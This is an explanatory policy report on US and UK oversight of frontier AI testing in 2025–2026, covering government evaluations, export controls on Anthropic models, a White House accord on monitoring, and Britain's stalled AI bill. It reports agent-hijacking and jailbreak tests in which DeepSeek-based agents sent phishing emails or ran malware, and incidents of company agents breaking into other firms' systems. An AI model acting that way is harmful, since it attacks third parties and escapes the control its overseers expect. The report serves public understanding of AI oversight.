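In a security test for agent hijacking, evaluators gave an agent an ordinary task in a simulated environment and tried to derail it with malicious instructions. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, followed those instructions 12 times as often on average as the American frontier models did. Some sent phishing emails or ran malware. In another test, the evaluators used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model ignores its safeguards. R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly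 malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

The best American model also solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. The centre found that one American model was 35% cheaper on average for similar performance.

The security results are the most useful part. A few unlucky prompts can't explain a gap of 94% to 8%, and hijacking matters to any business that lets an agent read its email. The cost result is weaker because it depends on which American model the evaluators choose for comparison and on prices that change often, and it has little to do with safety. The jailbreak figure is of limited use for judging the risk from a determined attacker, who can download an open-weight model and train the safeguards away.

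The centre also has a conflict of interest. Its parent department wants the world to buy American AI, and the centre's own task list includes helping to secure American dominance of international standards. This affects which comparisons the centre makes and which ones it puts at the top of a press release. It doesn't make the numbers wrong, and other laboratories can test the same DeepSeek models because the weights are public.

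The centre has continued to examine Chinese models. It evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026, according to NIST, and later Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

### Directors, money and silence

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director in April 2026, and the White House removed him after four days. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, then also became the centre's acting director.

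The White House was already involved in running the centre by then. In about April, Lutnick had invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to co-manage it, according to an account Reuters relayed in October. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department were the reason for moving the centre's leaders closer. Some people outside government think a centre near the president might get more attention and money. Others worry that officials could soften its findings to please the industry.

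The centre has a regular budget of about $10 million a year, plus a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. Transformer therefore puts the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million and the British institute's at almost six times that, not eight.

Transformer offers some evidence of the difference in practice. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute but none found by the American centre. The comparison is fairly damning, although it would miss anything the centre found in classified tests or reported privately.

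In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. But by late November NIST's website carried the assessment of GLM-5.2, a model released on 16 June, and the centre had issued guidance on preparing for incidents during training and testing. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), a November Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast, is therefore too broad in saying that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The restriction may apply mainly to American models, or the administration may have relaxed it.

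The guidance appeared under the centre's third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 29 September Trump had signed Executive Order 14434, which directed agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Reuters was using the centre's new name by 12 October, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* confirms it.

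The tasks on that page are almost word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The order also leaves their scope unchanged, because it defines super intelligence as whatever the existing statute calls artificial intelligence. The statute covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, so the order's definition of super intelligence includes email spam filters.

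| Date | Document | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | Biden's executive order | Added standards and testing work, and a duty on developers to report test results |
| August 2024 | Agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic | Added access before and after release |
| January 2025 | Trump's revocation | Dropped the reporting duty |
| June 2025 | Lutnick's statement and task list | Dropped "safety" from the name; added work on foreign models and foreign regulation |
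| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Added political slant to the evaluation of Chinese models |
| May 2026 | Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Added three developers; provided for classified testing |
| September 2026 | Executive Order 14434 | Changed the terminology, and with it the centre's name |

### How the White House came to influence releases

No American statute requires a developer to get a licence before it releases a model. In June 2026 the administration instead used export controls, which the Commerce Department imposed on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in a letter to the company (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). An Amazon researcher had found a jailbreak in Fable 5 that might help someone carry out cyberattacks, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told officials about it. Anthropic said the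 jailbreak also worked on models that had been on the market for months.

The order came on 12 June, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including customers in the United States. An export control can affect domestic customers because American rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the country. To comply, a company that sells access over the internet would have to know every user's nationality.

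On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for both these models and future ones, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

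It is unclear whether the law allows this. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the department broad powers over goods, software and technical information that cross a border. Mythos 5 stayed on servers in the United States while customers elsewhere sent it questions, and Reddie points out that nobody has settled whether that counts as an export. The department does have a quick procedure for acting against a single company. In 2025 it restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chips to China by sending Nvidia a private letter. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Chipmakers Confirm New US Export Licensing Approach, Consistent With US-China Framework Agreement* explains the rule behind that letter. It is unclear whether the letter to Anthropic relied on the same rule.

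The centre seems to have tested the Anthropic model a few days before the model went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities. Transformer concludes that the evaluation had little influence, and attributes the decision to a struggle among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, the treasury secretary and several business leaders.

OpenAI never received such an order, but it delayed the wider release of GPT-5.6 after talks with the government and at first offered the model only to vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said extensive testing was not a bad idea but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

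In July the government became more involved in choosing customers. Anthropic and OpenAI each had a programme that gave selected organisations early access to models with strong cyber skills, and the government now had to approve both lists of partners, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House called participation voluntary, but people familiar with the matter who spoke to CNBC disputed this. Both accounts may be partly right. No law obliged the companies to submit their lists, but they had just seen the department take two of Anthropic's products off the market for more than two weeks.

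| Step in 2026 | Order or request | Legal force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (June) | Order | Export control law, though its reach is disputed |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 (June) | Agreed after talks | None known |
| Approval of partner lists (July) | "Voluntary", according to the White House | None known |
| Holding models back from British testers (September) | Request | None |
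| White House accord (September) | Voluntary commitment | Indirect, if a company misleads customers or investors |

The improvised approach let the administration act within days, which a licensing statute might not have allowed. But a statute would have set a standard for models to meet and a process for appeals. Anthropic had neither in June, and other developers could not tell from its case what would get their own models blocked.

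### The accord of 29 September

On the day he signed the order on terminology, Trump also signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It followed a summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into other companies' systems. The accord calls on every company that trains and deploys frontier models to set up four layers of control:

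- **Monitoring.** The company watches what its models can do during training and deployment, and makes sure that they do not hack into other systems.
- **An internal team.** Its staff check that the monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator.** It makes the same check independently.
- **A committee of the board.** Its members receive the reports and oversee the repairs.

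The accord does not name an auditor or a common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Companies can therefore hire their own evaluators, limit what those evaluators see, and replace them. The administration has not said how it will check that companies keep their promises. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what role remains for government testers if companies are also hiring their own.

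Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but are not among the five companies whose testing agreements the centre has announced. Microsoft has a testing agreement, but its chief executive attended the White House meeting without signing the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it may also have some legal force. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), notes that a company that breaks a public promise can face a claim for deceptive practices, or action by the securities regulator if it misled investors. Customers could also write the four layers into contracts, and courts might eventually treat them as the ordinary standard of care. These routes are all slow and mostly apply after something has gone wrong.

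### The intelligence chief and his task force

On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force that coordinates federal AI policy. Clayton had been in the intelligence job since August and chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its vice chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, according to the Hindustan Times article *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

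The force has 120 days to report on AI risks, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation, so its deadline is February 2027 at the earliest. Under its reported charter, it will also consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. Such a requirement would fill a gap that the centre's voluntary agreements cannot.

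Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice objects to putting intelligence and defence officials in charge of AI policy. He thinks this treats model safety as a matter for secrecy and executive discretion, and sidelines consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, said the force lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress.

### Bills in Congress and laws in the states

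The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee considered in late June 2026, would write the centre's existing tasks into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Some lawmakers wanted more, but House rules barred the bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. The bill would also order a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST and give it more powers. Like the statute that companies asked for in 2024, it would not require developers to cooperate.

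A more ambitious draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million and have the centre license independent auditors. Frontier developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. The draft had not been introduced by July. It would also override state AI laws more broadly than most Democrats could accept, and Transformer judged that this had all but ended its chances in that Congress.

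Some American developers were already subject to binding state law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law does not require them to give models to outside testers. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

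### What companies, unions and voters asked for

Companies have at times asked for regulation, but they disagree about what kind. Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models, but Congress did not create one. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and the governor signed it that month. The six companies that signed the White House accord agreed only that it "may make sense" to turn its steps into law over time.

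Business groups were more comfortable with the centre as it was. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, welcomed the May agreements and wanted the federal government to lead the testing of frontier models, with companies taking part voluntarily, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. The industry largely got this arrangement. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, but by November the centre's regular budget was still $10 million. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, had asked Congress to give the centre resources and authority when it was renamed in 2025. More than a year later, the centre still had no power to compel a developer.

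Unions had more success in protecting state laws than in shaping federal testing. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, and the Teamsters opposed the ban, as did many state officials from both parties. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Because unions were only part of the opposition, it is hard to say how much they influenced the result. In October 2025 the AFL-CIO published its own principles on AI, which dealt mostly with work, including bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses of AI by employers, and a say for workers in how companies develop AI. Neither the centre's task list nor the accord covers these subjects.

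In a Quinnipiac University poll, 71% of voters preferred stricter guardrails on AI and 73% said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The same report describes the switch to the term "super intelligence" as an attempt to improve the technology's image. A poll like this shows which way people lean but is a poor guide to how many would change their vote over AI.

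Companies and investors spent heavily ahead of the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million and favoured light national rules over state ones. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. The members elected in November could not vote on a bill before January 2027.

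Public alarm had some effect on the administration. In September an Anthropic engineer resigned with a warning about the dangers of AI, and the Associated Press links the reaction to a series of policy changes, including Clayton's appointment. Trump still dismissed guardrails that month, writing that the only one AI needed was a strong and smart president. According to WSOC-TV, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November that the company would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety. No federal testing law required the delay.

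## The United States asks developers to hold models back from British testers

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to people who spoke anonymously to Politico. By then Anthropic had released one model, Claude Mythos 5.1, only to American organisations, so the institute had not received it. In October a British minister announced that the institute was testing the latest models. Neither government is known to have published the request or the terms on which it ended.

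### Warning signs over the summer

British officials had some reason to expect this. When the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, the British government lobbied for an exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that a source told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. American officials hinted that they would rather lift the controls for everyone, which they did at the end of the month. British testers had fared better than British customers. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute had worked with both models before their release, according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

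OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 later that month after two White House offices, including the Office of the National Cyber Director, asked it to. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. An executive order in June had promised a voluntary process for developers to show the government their models 30 days before a wider release. At the end of that month, OpenAI's executives said no such process existed yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. The administration met companies in early August to settle the process, which was to cover only closed models, those their developers tightly control. According to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), it was unclear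 how the government would carry out or enforce the process. The British therefore had no published timetable to hold the US government to when it later told developers to wait for an American review.

In July the House of Commons science committee warned that the American restrictions showed how even an ally's decisions could cut Britain off from critical technology, according to MLex's *AI sector in UK needs sovereign strategy to avoid tech cutoff* (2026). The Cabinet Office then ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access to the newest models would mean. The Financial Times reported the order in August, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*.

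### Mythos 5.1 and the director's letter

On 1 September Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5.1 went on general sale with the company's standard safeguards. Mythos 5.1 had looser safeguards for approved work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and was available only to certain US organisations, as eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) explains. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible.

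The Financial Times reported about a week later that the British institute was not among the organisations with access. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of testing before a release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Some British officials suspected that Anthropic had acted at Washington's request, but the Financial Times could not confirm this. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release only the week before.

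The institute was already under pressure from Parliament for a different reason. On 7 September Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, wrote to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, to complain that a request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute had then offered a date when members would be away. Byrne asked for a reply by 15 September (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

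De Zoete wrote to Byrne that month. He acknowledged that the institute had no access to Mythos 5.1, but pointed to the Astra test and wrote that the institute's relationships let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", as Mint quotes him. His careful wording did not claim access to all models. The institute, a public body that had routinely tested Anthropic's models before release, was now in the same position as any foreign customer.

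The institute could still have bought access to Fable 5.1, but only with the filters on, which is little use for its cyber tests.

### The request and the American reason

Politico published its story on 24 September. According to CNA, the story named the Office of the National Cyber Director as the source of the request and relied on a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. The official said the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the official added that the policy applied to the two developers "because they're American companies", and to every new frontier model. A British official, also unnamed, confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

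The reason makes sense for a model that is good at finding software flaws, because an agency would want to repair its own systems before more people have the tool. It is a weaker reason to keep the model from an ally's testers, who study models and report weaknesses to the developer. The US government could have cited the institute's July tests, in which agents targeted real people on the open internet, but the official does not mention them in the quoted remarks.

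The phrase "every new frontier model" is also hard to reconcile with the institute's early access to Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The claim could still be true if American testers went first each time and finished early enough for the British to test before launch. In that case, the harm would depend on how long the American review took. A three-day wait would do the institute little harm, but a wait until launch day would prevent it from testing that model before deployment.

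Politico published the story two days after Prime Minister Andy Burnham met Trump in New York. Burnham had spent the week at the United Nations promoting the institute for a leading role in AI safety, and he wanted a single set of global principles and standards. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard. The British government neither confirmed nor denied the request in its reply to Politico's story. It said the institute continued to work closely with the US government and with AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and that no country could tackle these risks alone.

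### How much of the reversal is on record

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had reinstated the institute's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after lobbying by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal a big win for Britain. Narayan said at Imperial College London the next day that the government had worked with Washington and the developers "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. According to The Tribune, the talks had run from a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland to the meetings in New York.

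"Retain" implies that the institute had never lost its access, and The Indian Express notes that ministers never confirmed a loss beyond Mythos 5.1. The only model Narayan named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Politico's story had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his example is little evidence of whether those two had resumed sharing. Better evidence about OpenAI came in December, when the institute published its results on GPT-6.2 Astra. There is less public evidence about Anthropic. By late November the company was offering a successor, Claude Mythos 5.2, to vetted organisations, and its product page no longer described access as limited to the United States. The page does not mention the British institute.

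| Claim | Who stands behind it |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to US organisations | Anthropic, publicly |
| The institute had no access to Mythos 5.1 | De Zoete, in his letter |
| It tested GPT-6 Astra before release | De Zoete and the Cabinet Office |
| The White House asked two developers to wait for a US review | Unnamed American and British officials |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of a US request | Suspicion among unnamed British officials |
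| The White House reversed its position | Press reports; Narayan spoke of retaining access |
| The institute was testing Gemini 4 Argon on 12 October | Narayan, publicly |

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access came back after 17 days, but that is the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories, and the real interruption may have been longer or shorter. By the time of the Telegraph story, Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 for at least 40 days, since 1 September or earlier. Nobody has shown that OpenAI withheld anything. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies launched on 22 September, but ITPro could not get confirmation from either company.

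### Whether a British law would have secured the models

In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the minister compared the present with 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate because earlier laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. It started with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He argued that laws need expert institutions behind them. But the AI Security Institute lacks the legal right of entry that the inspectors had, and most of the models it wants to see are developed by American companies, while the mills were in Britain.

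Only legislation could give the institute a right of access, and several British politicians want it to have one. The effect would depend on what triggers the duty. If developers had to give the institute a model before selling it in the United Kingdom, the duty would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not selling there. It might have applied to Fable 5.1, but if it covered only the product as sold, the institute would have received a model with its filters on. The law would have to cover the underlying model, whatever name and safeguards the developer gives each version, and require the developer to switch the filters off for testing. Selling Fable 5.1 in Britain would then have given the institute a claim to what it needed from Mythos 5.1.

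A sales-based duty would also miss models that are dangerous in Britain without being on sale there. An agent running in California can attack a server in Leeds. A foreign state could also steal a model. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the institute, told The Guardian that the AI companies' security would not stop an adversarial country from doing so.

A duty to share every frontier model before its release anywhere in the world would close that gap in law. Parliament could pass such a law, but Britain could enforce it only against people, money and business within its reach. Britain's biggest threat would be to shut a developer out of the British market. A company that expected to lose more by defying the US government could pay the fine or leave, and if it left, British users would lose its products. The sales-based duty has the same limit, and a developer can also avoid it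 by delaying its British launch.

The value of either law would also depend on how hard Washington was prepared to press developers. The September request carried no known penalty. With such a law in place, a developer that wanted to keep working with the British could have answered that it had no choice, and the White House would have had to back down or issue a formal order. When the Commerce Department issued one in June, Anthropic complied despite the doubts about its legal basis. If a British statute and an American order conflicted, an American company would very probably obey the American order.

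Europe's experience in June offers some support for this. The European Union had a binding AI law, but its users still lost access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 along with everyone else. The European Commission objected that security was a shared problem and that such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Minval Politika. The parallel is imperfect because the controls cut off customers and were not aimed at government testers.

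A British statute would therefore protect the institute better against informal pressure than against a determined American government. Without needing American consent, it could also require the institute to tell Parliament when a developer refuses it a model, so the public would not have to learn of the refusal from a newspaper, as it did with Mythos 5.1.

An agreement between the two governments would deal with the obstacle more directly, since the reported objection came from the White House. It could let American testers go first but limit how long they take, and specify who sees the results. The April 2024 memorandum between the British and American institutes does not appear to include such terms. The institutes promised a common approach to testing and at least one joint exercise on a publicly accessible model, according to IET, and GZERO Media noted at the time that the two countries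 had not disclosed how they would cooperate. The American centre has since made its own testing agreements with five developers, so Washington does not need British help to see a model early.

Britain can offer its institute's larger budget and record of finding flaws in return. But unless the two countries make such an agreement a treaty, a president can abandon it almost as easily as a company can withdraw from a voluntary one. Trump's hostility to international AI rules makes a treaty unlikely. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* reports that when a journalist asked Narayan whether domestic safeguards were futile without closer alignment with the US, he called government measures "an important part of the toolkit" and said Britain would go further than its allies where public safety required it.

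## United Kingdom: the law that was promised and not passed

Labour won the general election of July 2024 on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful AI models. By early December 2026 the government had not introduced a bill, and the AI Security Institute still had no statutory footing and no power to demand access to a model. Ministers' reasons for waiting changed several times. Meanwhile two parliamentary committees, campaign groups and eventually some people in the AI companies called for the government to step in, though they wanted different things.

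### From the manifesto to the lapsed draft

The Conservative government decided in 2023 against an AI law and a dedicated AI regulator. According to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, it wanted to stay flexible and agile and to encourage innovation. Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's planned laws, repeated the aim but listed no AI bill.

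By September 2024 the press was describing a short, two-part bill that would make companies' existing safety commitments legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), written jointly with people from industry, universities and civil society. Sixteen companies had made those commitments at the Seoul summit that May, promising to assess the risks of their models, set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they would stay below them, and decide what to do if a model crossed one.

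In January 2025 the government replied to a report on AI by the Commons science committee. It agreed that AI needed its own legislation and said it would "shortly" consult on binding rules for the most powerful models. It also promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). The government wanted the statutory footing to strengthen the institute's voluntary work with developers, so it could have kept this second promise in full and still left every developer free to refuse to work with the institute.

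The consultation did not appear that spring. In February 2025 The Guardian reported that the bill, which ministers had hoped to publish before Christmas, would not arrive before the summer. The government said publicly that it was still refining its proposals. Labour sources told the newspaper that ministers wanted to stay close to the new Trump administration and worried that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The government's conduct that month fits their account. Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, and Technology Secretary Peter Kyle said in Munich that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*).

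A second delay followed in June, when the Guardian reported that Kyle now wanted a "comprehensive" bill covering copyright as well as safety, and that it would not be ready before the next King's Speech. This tied a fairly narrow safety measure, based on promises the companies had already made, to one of the most bitterly contested questions in British technology policy. There was a case for combining the two subjects, since both concern the same companies.

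*AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, a contributor's article published on the Labour news site LabourList in December 2025, quoted the manifesto back at the government and attributed the delay to "competing priorities". That is probably true of most bills that do not appear, and it doesn't explain why the government put other priorities ahead of AI.

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, and his government was no more committed to a bill than Starmer's had been. In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Reuters that he would look at regulation if it became the right way to keep the public safe, but did not want to be "obsessing only with the mechanism". He said Britain already saw frontier models before release, which he called "really, really unique", according to ITPro's *Reports*. Within about a month, Anthropic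 released a model that the institute could not test. On 18 September The Guardian reported that the draft plans for legislation had lapsed.

### The claim that Britain has already banned superintelligence

At Labour's conference later that month, Narayan gave a new reason for not legislating. He said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses people at most intellectual work. The country, he said, lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He therefore would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*).

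John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that the minister was overstating the law. Training a model in Britain on copyrighted work without a licence can infringe copyright, but it is unlikely to be a crime, so the owner of the work has to sue. The courts have also settled little. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the closest case so far, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. The High Court then rejected another claim because it found that the model did not store copies of the images.

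The argument about data centres is also odd, because the government is trying to build more of them. Narayan said in the same interview that he wanted enough capacity for a minimum of "sovereign capability". His former department estimated that Britain had 1.6 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in autumn 2024, and official projections for 2030 range from 3.3 to 6.3 gigawatts.

Even if he were right on both points, Britain could still need a bill. The manifesto promise was about companies whose models British people use, and most of those companies train their models in the United States. A ban on training in Britain would not affect a model trained in California and sold in London. Buyers could find nothing in British law aimed specifically at frontier models. The existing laws either cover particular sectors, such as medical devices or financial services, or are very general emergency legislation,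 such as the Civil Contingencies Act 2004.

### Who pressed for what

The institute tests frontier models for dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of human control. Several of the loudest demands for an AI law were about unrelated issues.

The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of most British unions, published its own Artificial Intelligence (Regulation and Employment Rights) Bill in April 2024, before the election. The bill would have required employers who use AI to hire, manage or dismiss people to assess the risks of these systems and consult workers before introducing them. It would also have given workers the right to an explanation and to have a person review important decisions. It would not have required anyone to test a frontier model. Bias is a large part of unions' concern about automated hiring, but it is outside the institute's remit. Even a law that gave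 the institute every power it lacks would meet none of the TUC's demands, so unions had little reason to treat the frontier bill as their own.

AI companies and the creative industries disagreed over copyright. In December 2024 the government consulted on letting developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. The trade body techUK favoured an exception for training, while musicians, writers and publishers fought the plan. In spring 2025 peers repeatedly amended a data bill to make developers disclose what they had used, but the government got the bill through Parliament without those amendments. The dispute was still going on in June 2026, when a peer complained in the House of Lords that companies were taking creative work "unremunerated, unrespected and unconsented to" (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

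Campaigners concentrated on frontier models. ControlAI, a group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, proposed that the institute become a regulator that licenses frontier developers and prohibits certain capabilities, such as unauthorised self-replication and autonomous self-improvement. Its briefing for politicians says the government has already promised to move the institute from an advisory to a statutory body. The government did promise this, but the promise did not include licensing powers.

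According to UnHerd (2026), ControlAI also drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in early September 2026, the day before the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. It was the latest of several private members' bills on AI. Such bills rarely become law unless the government gives them parliamentary time, and they are mainly used to make ministers explain themselves. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, responded to the warnings from Anthropic's staff by calling for a multinational treaty.

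AI companies' position on frontier testing shifted, or at least became more public, during 2026. In July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a global testing framework led by the United States. A company that sells worldwide would presumably prefer one American-led test to a separate British one. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out principles for legislation that included risk assessments, audits, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

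Some MPs worried about how close companies were to government. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, a Commons committee asked ministers in a letter published by UK Parliament whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. The committee also raised concern about a new global lobbying role for Matt Clifford, who chaired the state research agency ARIA and had advised the prime minister on AI. Such a job move is not evidence that anyone changed a policy, but it helps explain why the committee would not simply accept assurances from people in the industry that voluntary arrangements work.

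Surveys found strong public support for regulation. In late 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 UK residents. Of these, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. The question covered AI in general, including facial recognition and welfare decisions, so the result is only weak evidence of views on frontier models. In a more relevant poll for ControlAI in January 2025, YouGov found that 87% of 2,344 British adults favoured a law that would make developers prove their systems safe before release.

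At these sample sizes, neither result is likely to be noise, but both probably overstate how much voters care. Neither question mentioned a drawback, such as waiting longer for a new model or losing investment, and few people are likely to tell a pollster that companies should release systems without showing they are safe. The peer who complained about creative work quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that government policy was "increasingly out of step with public attitudes". That seems right about the direction of public opinion, but ministers evidently did not expect to lose votes over it.

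### Should the tester become the regulator?

The Tony Blair Institute paper gave the fullest early answer to whether the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, should have regulatory powers, and argued that it should not. It warned that such powers would undermine the AI Safety Institute's trusted position and its relationship with industry. It compared the institute with the National Physical Laboratory, whose measurements people trust because it has no stake in enforcement. The paper recommended making the institute an independent technical body in law, with operational freedom and limited political control.

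A developer that finds something alarming in an unreleased model has little to lose by showing it to scientists who cannot punish anyone, and may get useful help. If the same scientists could block the release, the developer's lawyers would want to read every message first. The institute also needs the model's filters switched off and engineers who will answer its questions, and a legal order is a poor way to get candid answers from them.

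But the events of 2026 showed that trust between British scientists and American companies is not much help when a third party objects. The institute had kept its trusted position and still could not test Mythos 5.1, and the reported obstacle to testing later models was a request from the White House.

The paper also weakens its own case by proposing that the institute share information with existing regulators, partly so that they can hold developers to account for broken commitments. A developer who knows this will be careful about what it tells the institute, even if the institute itself cannot issue fines. Separating the two bodies would keep scientists out of enforcement decisions, but developers would remain candid only if the law also specified which findings the scientists must pass on and which they may withhold.

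Another part of the paper is now dated. It argued in 2024 that frontier systems posed limited cyber, biological and national security risks, so restrictive rules were not yet justified on those grounds. Since then, models have taken over the institute's hardest simulated network. The paper did predict that such risks would grow, which is why it called for a bill, and it accepted that a new regulator might eventually be needed. It also cautioned against framing the institute's role solely as a matter of national security, and the government came close to doing so five months later.

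Their warning about delay has proved more accurate. They thought the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had been less effective because an earlier government never carried out its plan to make it independent. They asked ministers not to repeat the mistake with the institute.

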